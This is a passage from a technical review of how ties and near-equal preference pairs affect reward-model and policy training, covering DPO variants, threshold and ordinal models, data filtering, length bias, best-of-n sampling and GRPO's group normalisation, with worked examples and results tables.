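Keeping ties helped most clearly on new pairs. Chen and colleagues tested the translation models on 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs from a different year's test set. After DPO on clear pairs only, the average reward gap on tied pairs was close to zero, but its standard deviation was 13.2. In most cases, the model therefore gave one of two nearly equal translations a much higher reward, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. With DPO-RK, the standard deviation fell to 1.3. Under Rao and Kupper's rule, DPO-RK recognised 71.7% of the ties, compared with 33.1% for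 DPO on clear pairs. However, it recognised fewer of the clear pairs (74.5% instead of 87.1%).

When each pair has a single label, dropping a tie removes the only label that would keep the model from strongly preferring one output. The worked example doesn't show this problem because it assumes many labels for one pair.

### Why ties hurt ordinary DPO

Ordinary DPO has no tie outcome. Guo and colleagues point out that it therefore favours the nominal winner of a tied pair even when the two rewards are already equal.

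The size of each update is proportional to a weight, σ(−m), where m is the current margin between winner and loser. A clear pair that has reached a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, while a tied pair whose margin stays near zero keeps a weight of about 0.5. As training goes on, tied pairs therefore account for a growing share of the total update size.

Chen and colleagues' training records fit this account. In the translation task, adding ties to the data made margins on clear pairs grow much less, while margins on tied pairs hardly grew and the update weights stayed high. The researchers also give a theoretical reason why ties limit how much the model changes in training. If each output in a tied pair truly wins half the time, the ideal DPO policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the starting model. This constraint applied to half the pairs in the translation data.

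Some of the damage from adding ties to DPO's training data probably comes from their arbitrary labels, not just from holding the model back. Weakening DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model did not fix the problem: at a distance of about 51 from it, DPO scored 66.5 in translation with clear pairs only and 66.0 with ties added.

In another test on summaries, Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair. DPO's win rate was 58.6% with the original labels and 60.9% with the swapped ones. This difference is well within the noise, so the original labels seem to have carried little information about quality. With the same penalty, DPO without the tied pairs reached 63.7%, DPO-RK 68.0% and DPO-D 68.8%.

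### TODO and human-labelled ties

TODO, the method of Guo and colleagues, also puts Rao and Kupper's formula into DPO, but with a lower threshold. Their usual setting of ε = 0.5 makes equal outputs tie about a quarter of the time. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, counting a pair as tied when GPT-4 had given both answers the same score. They then scored the models on MT-Bench:

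| Share of ties in training | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but ties can't explain all of its lead. With Mistral, the lead was largest when the training data had no ties, and TODO's own score fell as ties replaced clear pairs. Without ties, TODO differs from DPO only in subtracting ε from the reward gap, which makes the model push winners and losers further apart. The same shift may explain some of the gains in Chen and colleagues' experiments, since they trained DPO-RK and DPO-D only on data that included ties.

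Ties did not always hurt DPO either. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral averaged 69.3 before preference training and 66.2 after DPO without ties. After DPO with 10% and 20% ties, the average was 70.6 and 70.8 respectively, but with 30% ties it was 65.6. DPO without ties may have changed the model too much, and a moderate share of ties may have limited the change.

Guo and colleagues also used votes from Arena, where people had marked ties themselves. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, DPO's accuracy on test pairs fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. TODO's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5% with ε = 0.1, but only from 77.5% to 77.9% with the usual ε = 0.5. Adding Arena ties improved both methods' results on MT-Bench. Among these studies, this is the most direct test of human ties, and it shows a small benefit at most.

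Changing the threshold between roughly 0.1 and 0.8 made little difference on most of the datasets, but at 1.2, training diverged on three of the four.

### More than one threshold

Afsharrad and colleagues extend the threshold idea to graded labels by placing several thresholds along the range of possible reward gaps. The band around zero corresponds to "equal", the next band on each side to "slightly better", and so on. The probability that A is better by at least a given level is σ(g − ζ), where ζ is the threshold for that level. With only two thresholds, equally far from zero on either side, the model is the same as Rao and Kupper's.

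Take outputs with strengths 4 and 1 again, keep the first threshold at log 2, and add a second one at log 8 for "much better". The predicted labels are:

| A much better | A slightly better | Equal | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 8.1% | 3.0% |

Developers fit the thresholds together with the rewards, so they don't have to guess how large a difference in reward "slightly better" represents. Training needs a penalty on large thresholds, because otherwise a model that orders every training pair correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up all its rewards and thresholds by the same factor. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead applies ordered levels to the quality of each individual output.

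Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and compared their method with the three adjustments to the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. Across the three models, two datasets and two reward-model benchmarks, the version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven of twelve comparisons. Its largest lead over the older methods was 4.1 percentage points and its largest deficit was 3.9, so it looks better overall, but not reliably.

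Its advantage was clearer in predicting the labels themselves. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, its prediction was within one level of the rater's label 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the older methods, and the best of these was within one level 48.7% of the time.

They also report that when the model scored the wrong output higher on RewardBench, the margin averaged 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Part of this difference may come from scale, because the penalty on thresholds also keeps rewards small.

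The thresholds can absorb some consistent quirks in how people use the scale. When the researchers moved every training label by one level, performance barely changed. Separate thresholds on the two sides might even absorb position bias, provided the data always lists the output shown first as A. A tendency to favour the first output would then make the band for "equal" lopsided instead of distorting the rewards. A preference for longer answers would still affect the rewards.

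## What a reward model learns from forced choices between near-equal outputs

When a rater has to pick the better of two nearly equal outputs, what the reward model learns depends on how the rater decided. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss shows how much a guess or a habit affects the model.

### When a coin flip decides

Let g be A's reward minus B's. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to g is σ(g) − 1 if A wins and σ(g) if B wins. Training moves g in the direction that lowers the loss, so a win for A raises g and a win for B lowers it. If a fair coin picks the winner, the average slope is

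½(σ(g) − 1) + ½σ(g) = σ(g) − ½ = ½ tanh(g/2)

This is positive when A scores higher, negative when B scores higher, and zero when the scores are equal, so on average coin-flip labels pull the gap toward zero. The pull is nearly proportional to the gap when the gap is small and levels off when it is large. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for DPO on pairs where each output is equally likely to be the winner.

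A single label never gives this average. The two possible slopes always differ by exactly 1, so their standard deviation is ½ at any gap. At a gap of 0.1, the average pull is 0.025, a twentieth of the standard deviation.

### When the longer output usually wins

Now let g be the longer output's reward minus the shorter one's, and suppose the longer output wins with probability q. The average slope is

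q(σ(g) − 1) + (1 − q)σ(g) = σ(g) − q

It is zero when σ(g) = q, which means g = log(q/(1 − q)). For q = 0.7, the gap is 0.85.

The reward model can apply this gap to new texts because length is easy to read off any output. By adding 0.85 to the score of the longer output, it lowers its average loss on all such pairs at once. The table shows what a model with only this one weight would learn, plus or minus one standard error:

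| Near-equal pairs | Length reward if raters guess | Length reward if the longer output wins 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 0.20 | 0.85 ± 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.02 | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 ± 0.002 | 0.85 ± 0.002 |

When raters guess between near-equal outputs, a reward model trained on 100 pairs can learn a small reward for length by chance. This accidental reward disappears as the data grows, but the model still learns to reward length if raters habitually choose the longer output.

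### Clear and near-equal pairs together

Pairs with a clear winner limit how much the model can rely on length. Suppose that in half the pairs, one output is better by one unit of quality, and raters choose it 90% of the time. The better output is longer in half of these pairs, so length is unrelated to quality. In the other half of the data, the outputs are equally good, and raters choose the longer one 70% of the time.

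Let the reward be w_q for each unit of quality, plus w_l for being the longer output. The loss is lowest when

σ(w_q + w_l) + σ(w_q − w_l) = 1.8

σ(w_q + w_l) − σ(w_q − w_l) + 2σ(w_l) = 1.4

The solution is w_q = 2.34 and w_l = 0.62. Without the near-equal pairs, the weights would be log 9, or 2.20, for quality and zero for length. The fitted model matches none of the win rates exactly:

| Pairs | Share of data | Output whose win rate is shown | Actual | Fitted |
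|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better output is longer | 25% | better | 90% | 95% |
| Better output is shorter | 25% | better | 90% | 85% |
| Near-equal | 50% | longer | 70% | 65% |

This reward model still ranks every clear pair correctly. But it will score a longer output above a better one whenever the difference in quality is less than 0.62/2.34, or 26%, of the difference in a clear pair. The length weight depends on how common near-equal pairs are:

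| Share of near-equal pairs | Length weight | Quality advantage that length can outweigh, as a share of a clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 9% |
| 25% | 0.39 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.62 | 26% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 31% |

The two equations depend on the proportions of each kind of pair and the win rates, but not on the number of pairs, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change the solution. The standard error of the length weight is about 0.09 with 1,000 pairs and about 0.01 with 100,000, so the larger dataset only makes the learned weight more likely to be close to 0.62. Moya and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the same holds for spurious features in DPO.

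Dropping the near-equal pairs or splitting their labels evenly would bring the length weight to zero in this example. A third option, *BA-DPO* (2026), treats annotator bias as an amount added for an attribute that the developer names in advance, and removes that amount. It can correct for length only if the developer already suspects a length bias.

### Length in trained reward models

Trained reward models often favour longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a test in which researchers changed one feature of an answer while trying to keep the rest the same, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. Reward models and LLM judges preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and a more structured version 89.5% of the time.

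In tests with maths answers of different lengths, *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older reward model based on DeBERTa rewards verbosity, whereas state-of-the-art models can overcorrect and penalise it.

Correcting for length bias can go too far, because people sometimes want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that raters chose longer answers disproportionately often in preference datasets. It also cites a study in which balancing the lengths in the training data weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. None of these results shows how much of the length preference comes from near-equal pairs, since raters may also favour length in pairs with a clear difference.

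### The case for removing weak pairs

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. For each pair of outputs, they subtracted the rejected output's score from the chosen output's score and averaged the difference across the ten models. They called this average the preference strength. It is negative when the average score is higher for the output that the rater rejected.

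Training only on the weakest fifth of the pairs, where preference strength was below zero, harmed the reward model. A model trained only on the next fifth, where preference strength was close to zero, was right about half the time on validation pairs. Stronger pairs improved the model. Reversing the labels of the weakest pairs made them useful for training. This suggests that the model learned almost nothing from pairs with preference strength near zero, and that the damage came from pairs whose labels contradicted the rest of the data.

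However, a label that contradicts the rest of the data is not always a mistake. In the mixed dataset above, the reward model gives a negative strength to every near-equal pair that the shorter output won. Those pairs make up 15% of the data, and mislabelled clear pairs make up another 5%. If a developer removes the weakest 20%, the real errors are gone, but so is every near-equal pair that the shorter output won. The longer output's win rate among near-equal pairs then rises from 70% to 100%, which strengthens the preference for longer outputs. Reversing the labels instead has the same effect.

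*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) filters by the absolute size of the gap, which avoids this problem. Dropping the half of the mixed dataset with the smallest absolute gaps removes all the near-equal pairs, whichever output won. But an absolute filter also keeps pairs in which the model strongly disagrees with the label. If it drops more than half the data, it starts to remove clear pairs in which the better output is shorter, because their gap is 1.73, compared with 2.96 when the better output is longer. If only 40% of the data were kept, the better output would be the longer one in 62.5% of the remaining pairs, and length would begin to predict quality.

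Lin and colleagues start from the fact that each pair usually has a single label. If a population would prefer the chosen output with probability p, the ideal loss gives weight p to that label and 1 − p to the opposite one, whereas the usual loss gives all the weight to one label. They calculate the mean squared difference between the two losses as

[Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E(g²)

where E is the average and Var the variance over pairs. They conclude that pairs with high and consistent values of p are better for training. The bracket supports this, but the last factor is the average squared reward gap, which grows when a developer selects pairs with large gaps. The variance of a single label is a simpler reason to expect the same result. It is p(1 − p), or 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for one that raters decide correctly 90% of the time. Reducing the noise by repeated labelling is expensive: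 to estimate p within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 97 labels for an even pair.

In their experiments, Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to measure the gap in every pair, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained policies with these reward models and had GPT-4 compare the answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. The last row is for DPO:

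| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The best filtered subsets contained 40% to 60% of the pairs. The reported gains probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the researchers tried several subset sizes and reported the best, but the gains are large and appear in every row.

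Filtering hardly changed how often the reward models scored the chosen output higher on test pairs. It raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability that the model assigns to the chosen output. The increase is weak evidence of better judgement, because larger gaps between the two outputs' scores can raise calibrated accuracy without changing any ranking. If a model is right 70% of the time and all its gaps are 1.0, its calibrated accuracy is 59%. Doubling every gap raises it to 65%.

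### What a small margin under a model means

A filter of this kind relies on a reward model to identify which pairs are close. Lin and colleagues tested theirs by having GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest reward gaps, all 12 judgments agreed for more than half. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, all 12 agreed for fewer than 40%, and nearly 40% of the pairs had splits between 6–6 and 9–3.

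The gaps are therefore only loosely related to how hard the choice is. GPT-4 gave the same verdict at least 10 times out of 12 on roughly 60% of the pairs that the reward model could barely separate. It may have detected a difference that the reward model missed, or had a bias of its own.

Two reward models can also differ on which pairs are close. *Less is More* (2025) shows that the pair of answers with the largest margin under one strong reward model can have a small margin under another with a similar benchmark score. Its proposed method gives low priority to any pair that has a small margin under even one of its sources.

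People may disagree strongly about a pair with a small average margin, as they might about the *Oliver Twist* answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the reasons for disagreement in human-labelled datasets into ten categories. Most disagreements came from factors such as unclear tasks or differences in style, so it is unsafe to treat them as noise. A developer who removes every pair with a small margin will remove some of these disagreements along with the pairs that people can't tell apart.

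### The case for keeping them

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that weak pairs are useful if their labels can record that the preference is weak. They give each label a value Z from 0 to 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same". They then use Z and 1 − Z as the weights in the loss, in place of the two halves used for half-and-half labels.

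The paper's only assumption about raters is that the average of Z, which is 1 for "better" and 0.5 for "same", equals the share of the population that prefers the first output. If 80% prefer it, for example, raters could answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40%, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The paper suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that output.

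Under this assumption, every scale leads to the same average loss, so with unlimited data a reward model would learn the same rewards from any of them. Finer scales help when data is limited. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that a finer scale never increases the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a set of possible models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee on new data.

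The theorem deals with random noise, not with a bias that raters share. If the whole population picks the longer of two equal outputs 70% of the time, the theorem treats 0.7 as the correct average label, and a reward model learns that preference more efficiently from finer labels. The assumption about the average label can also fail when the scale changes. Raters who pick the longer output 70% of the time under forced choice might press "same" if they could, and the average label would then be 0.5.

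To test the effect of finer labels, Liu, Pan and colleagues simulated the raters. They took about 77,000 pairs from a public dataset, had a reward model with 27 billion parameters score them, and converted the score gaps into probabilities. From these they drew labels on different scales and trained two small models. On RewardBench, the accuracy was:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
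| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a third level, "same", brought most of the gain, partly because of how the researchers simulated the labels. With only two levels, a simulated rater with an 80% probability of picking the preferred output picks the other one 20% of the time. With three levels, the rater either picks the preferred output or answers "same", and never picks the other one. The "same" option therefore removes every wrong label, which is unlikely with human raters.

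In a second experiment, they held the training set at 32,768 pairs and changed the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

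On held-out pairs from the same dataset, every training mixture of ties and winners did slightly better than winners alone. On RewardBench, only three of the six mixtures did better, and most of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every output the same score.

Ties had a larger effect on the model's confidence. Without them, Gemma's average loss against the exact probabilities was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every output the same score. When ties made up 25% to 75% of the data, the loss was about 0.6. In the data without ties, the preferred output won every time, so nothing stopped the model from continually widening the gaps between its scores.

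### Later tests

More recent experiments with weak pairs have had mixed results. *RENEW* (2026) reports the most direct comparison, using models that predict what happens in simple games. Two predictions were tied when they had exactly the same error. The researchers tested two training methods in three games, either dropping tied pairs or labeling them 0.5. In the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties reduced the ordinary method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but slightly increased the *RENEW* method's error, from 0.078 to 0.085. Most differences were within the margin of error, and there was no consistent pattern.

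Pairs of near-equal outputs that are labeled with a winner generally make worse training data than pairs with a clear difference in quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) divides UltraFeedback into three parts by the difference between the scores of the two responses in each pair. DPO learned more slowly from the pairs with small differences and produced a weaker model. However, the paper also cites evidence that filtering out difficult pairs can make DPO's results worse.

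*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model scored 200 answers per prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% after DPO on pairs with one answer two standard deviations above the average score and one two below. When the second answer was instead one standard deviation above the average, the win rate was only 34.6%. Yet none of the pairings made the policy worse than before training. The reward model picked every winner, so even the close pairs had consistent labels.

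A simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) more closely resembles raters who guess. The researchers made between 10% and 80% of the pairs ambiguous, so that each output won between 40% and 60% of the time. As this share grew, decisions based on the learned reward got worse. They take this as support for filtering. But the ambiguous pairs replaced clear ones, so the result shows that they are less useful than clear pairs, not whether adding them to a fixed number of clear pairs does any harm.

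Developers can also keep weak pairs but give them less weight. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) multiplies each pair's loss by the stated strength of the preference, because this worked better in earlier tests than the plain loss or the version with a margin.

### Why filtering and keeping can both help

The mixed dataset may explain why the advice conflicts. In a Bradley-Terry model, one label gives d²p(1 − p) of information about a feature's weight, where d is the difference between the outputs on that feature and p is the probability that one of them wins. A clear pair with a quality difference of 1 and a 90% win rate gives 0.09 for the quality weight. A close pair with a quality difference of 0.1 gives about 0.0025, so it takes roughly 36 close pairs to learn as much about quality as from one clear pair.

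If the outputs differ in length by the same amount in both kinds of pair, a label on a close pair gives 0.25 units of information about the length weight, compared with 0.09 for a label on a clear pair. The model therefore learns little about quality from close pairs but a lot about whether length matters. It learns to favor longer outputs if raters habitually choose them, and to ignore length if raters label the pairs "equal".

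The label format explains part of the difference between the studies. Wang et al. and Lin et al. used HH-RLHF, where every weak pair has a winner, so they could only keep an unreliable label or drop it. Liu, Pan et al. could label a weak pair 0.5.

The source of the labels also matters. Humans labeled HH-RLHF, so its labels reflect whatever errors and habits those raters had. In the ordinal experiments, a large reward model supplied the probabilities, and a random draw turned them into labels that were unbiased by design. The small models could therefore learn only the large model's preferences, including any preference for length. RewardBench cannot show whether human raters would produce similar labels.

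None of these experiments has the same people label the same near-equal pairs both with and without an "equal" button, then trains one reward model on each set of labels and a third with those pairs left out. That comparison would separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the source.

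## Small score differences in policy training

A reward model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score, so even one trained on ties ranks nearly every pair. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) usually requires a reward model to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page has results for 188 models, and only about 2% of those results are ties. Some of the ties probably come from LLM judges that rated each answer from 1 to 10, because Malik and colleagues found that such judges often gave several answers the same rating.

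Developers use the scores to select outputs or to train the policy, so a difference of 0.01 can determine which output the policy learns to produce.

### Accuracy on close pairs

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters picked the better of two answers and marked how much better it was. The developers trained one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, and counted how often each gave the rater's choice the higher score:

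| Rater's label | Safety model, safety pairs | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

If raters had chosen at random between the answers in the closest pairs, no reward model could have predicted their choices more than 50% of the time on average. The extra five percentage points suggest that something in the texts predicted a few of the choices. Raters may have responded to a small difference in quality, or they may have had a habit such as choosing the longer answer.

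The developers add that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. That is plausible if training gives small score differences little weight, but some methods give them more.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) provides more recent but less direct evidence. It reports reward models' accuracy on votes from Arena, including a subset of pairs with similar responses. InternLM2-20B was right on 59.3% of the similar pairs and 63.1% of all pairs with English prompts. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 62.9% and 61.7%, respectively, so similar responses were not harder for every model. This does not contradict the Llama 2 table, because similar responses can still differ in quality.

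*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests the preference labels in HelpSteer3. When annotators agreed on the winner of a pair, the strength of their preferences helped predict whether one more annotator would agree. A strong preference may reflect a large difference in quality or just less noise in judging it, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

### Several correct answers to one prompt

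RewardBench 2 also has a subset called Ties, with 102 prompts that have more than one correct answer. For example, a request to name a color of the rainbow has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones. Malik and colleagues wrote these prompts by hand with some help from AI models.

The Ties score combines two tests. First, every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one. Second, the margin between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Here are invented scores from two reward models:

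| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Violet | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Both models pass the first test, but model 2 fails the second. It gives a policy 0.5 points for changing its answer from "brown" to "violet", and another 3.0 for changing from "violet" to "red". It rewards a policy more for always answering "red" than for avoiding wrong answers. Malik and colleagues included the second test because they want the reward for correctness to be larger than the reward for giving up variety among correct answers.

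The 21 leading models in the 2025 results scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on Ties. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2, and an LLM judge, LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, had the highest Ties score. A judge that rates on a coarse scale has an advantage in the second test because it can give all the correct answers the same rating.

Training data can greatly change the Ties score. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets. The best model scored 62.4 with the first dataset, 56.0 with the second and 87.6 with both. Combining the datasets helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct much less. It scored 69.1 and 71.1 with the individual datasets and 76.4 with both.

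A low Ties score did not necessarily lead to a weaker policy. One of Malik and colleagues' reward models scored only 31.1 on Ties, and another scored 51.7. After training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the policies that used these reward models averaged 60.2 and 59.5, respectively, on nine standard tests, up from 54.1 before training. However, they say that none of the tests they used for selecting outputs directly measures the skill that Ties tests, and the same may be true of these nine. A policy that always answered "red" would lose no points on a test that only checks whether the answer is correct.

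### Choosing the best of several equal outputs

In best-of-n sampling, a developer samples n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If the outputs are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, the top score is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean with 4 outputs, 1.77 with 16 and 2.51 with 100.

Choosing among outputs of equal quality does not lower quality, but the choice depends on whatever else affects the score. If the correlation between score and length is 0.5, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs is on average 0.88 standard deviations longer than a typical output. If lengths average 300 words with a standard deviation of 60, the selected output averages about 353 words.

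Usually the outputs differ a little in quality as well. Let the score be the sum of quality, with standard deviation σ_q, and an unrelated residual, with standard deviation σ_e. For the best of 16, the selected output's average advantage in quality, measured in units of σ_q, is

1.77 × σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

Replacing the σ_q on top with σ_e gives the advantage in the residual, in units of σ_e.

| Spread in quality compared with the residual | Advantage in quality | Advantage in the residual |
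|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Equal | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Half as large | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| A tenth as large | 0.18 | 1.76 |

The same reward model can therefore select mostly for quality on one prompt and almost entirely for length or style on another.

*Llama 2* plots the highest and the median reward among up to 100 samples, and interprets the difference between them as the potential gain from training on the best output. This difference would grow with the number of samples even if all the outputs were equally good, so the plot alone does not show that better outputs were available. Meta then trained the policy on the highest-reward outputs, a method called rejection sampling. If selection favors longer outputs, the policy learns to write longer ones, and the next round of samples comes from that policy.

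Near-equal outputs may become more common as policies improve. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers. They first generated the answers with several strong models, but so many of the 16 were correct that the test revealed little about the reward models. They used a weaker model instead.

### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of output i is

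Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because of the division, a group with tiny differences can have the same advantages as a group with large ones:

| Rewards in a close group | Rewards in a spread-out group | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.2 | −1.34 |
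| 0.81 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| 0.82 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.83 | 0.8 | 1.34 |

If these rewards are Bradley-Terry scores, people would prefer the highest-scoring output to the lowest-scoring one 50.7% of the time in the close group and 64.6% of the time in the other group.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) states the general rule that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. If seven of eight outputs have the same reward and the eighth scores slightly higher, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35. One correct answer among seven incorrect ones would get the same advantage. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one in the table.) With only two outputs, the advantages depend on just the sign of the reward difference, according to *When Rewards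 Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026).

Suppose the four outputs in the close group are equally good but have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the reward model adds 0.01 for every 100 words. The longest output gets an advantage of 1.34, the same as the clearly best output in the spread-out group. A preference for length that would hardly matter among outputs of different quality determines the advantages when the outputs are equally good.

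Developers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The close group's standard deviation is 0.011, so a constant of 0.0001 reduces its advantages by less than 1%.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true usefulness plus random noise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation sets the variance of the advantages to 1 in every group, so noise makes up a larger share of that variance when usefulness varies less. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, it accounts for 1% of the variance when usefulness has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 80% when usefulness has a standard deviation of 0.01. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error in the estimated update, which is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the standard deviation of the rewards halves and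 the noise stays the same, the limit quadruples.

As in reward-model training, random noise tends to cancel out over many prompts, whereas a preference for length does not.

### Pref-GRPO

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this amplification in models that generate images and calls it an "illusory advantage". Reward models give similar images nearly the same score, and the division turns the small differences between scores into large updates.

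The researchers trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward model, scores kept rising, but the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were closer together and its images deteriorated sooner, which fits the explanation, though two reward models can differ in many other ways.

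Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A second reward model compares the images in each group two at a time, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues also tried win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's own scores, with the higher-scoring image winning each comparison. They evaluated the results on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge, and on an older one, GenEval:

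| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training became more stable mainly because they replaced scores with comparisons. Their evidence is that converting the same UnifiedReward scores to win rates greatly reduced the dark style. On UniGenBench, however, most of the improvement came with the new pairwise reward model, which added 5.1 points after the conversion had added only 0.7.

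Their explanation for the effect of win rates is also incomplete. They argue that win rates have a larger spread than scores, but their formula still divides by the standard deviation. Four images with scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether they are computed from the scores or the win rates.

Using win rates instead of scores changes the advantages when the scores are unevenly spaced. If seven images have nearly identical scores and an eighth is far better, scores give the best image an advantage of about 2.47 and the others about −0.35. Win rates give the best image 1.43 and the other seven between −1.43 and 1.02. Win rates limit the influence of an extreme score, which may have helped here, but they also magnify tiny differences among the other images.

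Wang and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by reversing each comparison with a probability of 10%, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. They did not run a similar test with a consistent bias.

Win rates also take longer to compute. With eight images per prompt, reward time rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step, and with 16 it rose from 5 to 22 seconds. The number of requests matches one comparison per pair, so the pairwise model apparently compared each pair in only one order, and any position bias would remain.

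Training a pairwise model may also take more labels. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives an example where single scores describe people's preferences perfectly. A model that learns every pair separately cannot combine information about a response from its different comparisons. With K responses and the same number of labels, the upper limit on its error is roughly √K times larger than for a model that learns single scores, or about four times larger with 16 responses. The actual errors were not measured, and the comparison would change if the preferences were cyclic.

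### Keeping small differences small

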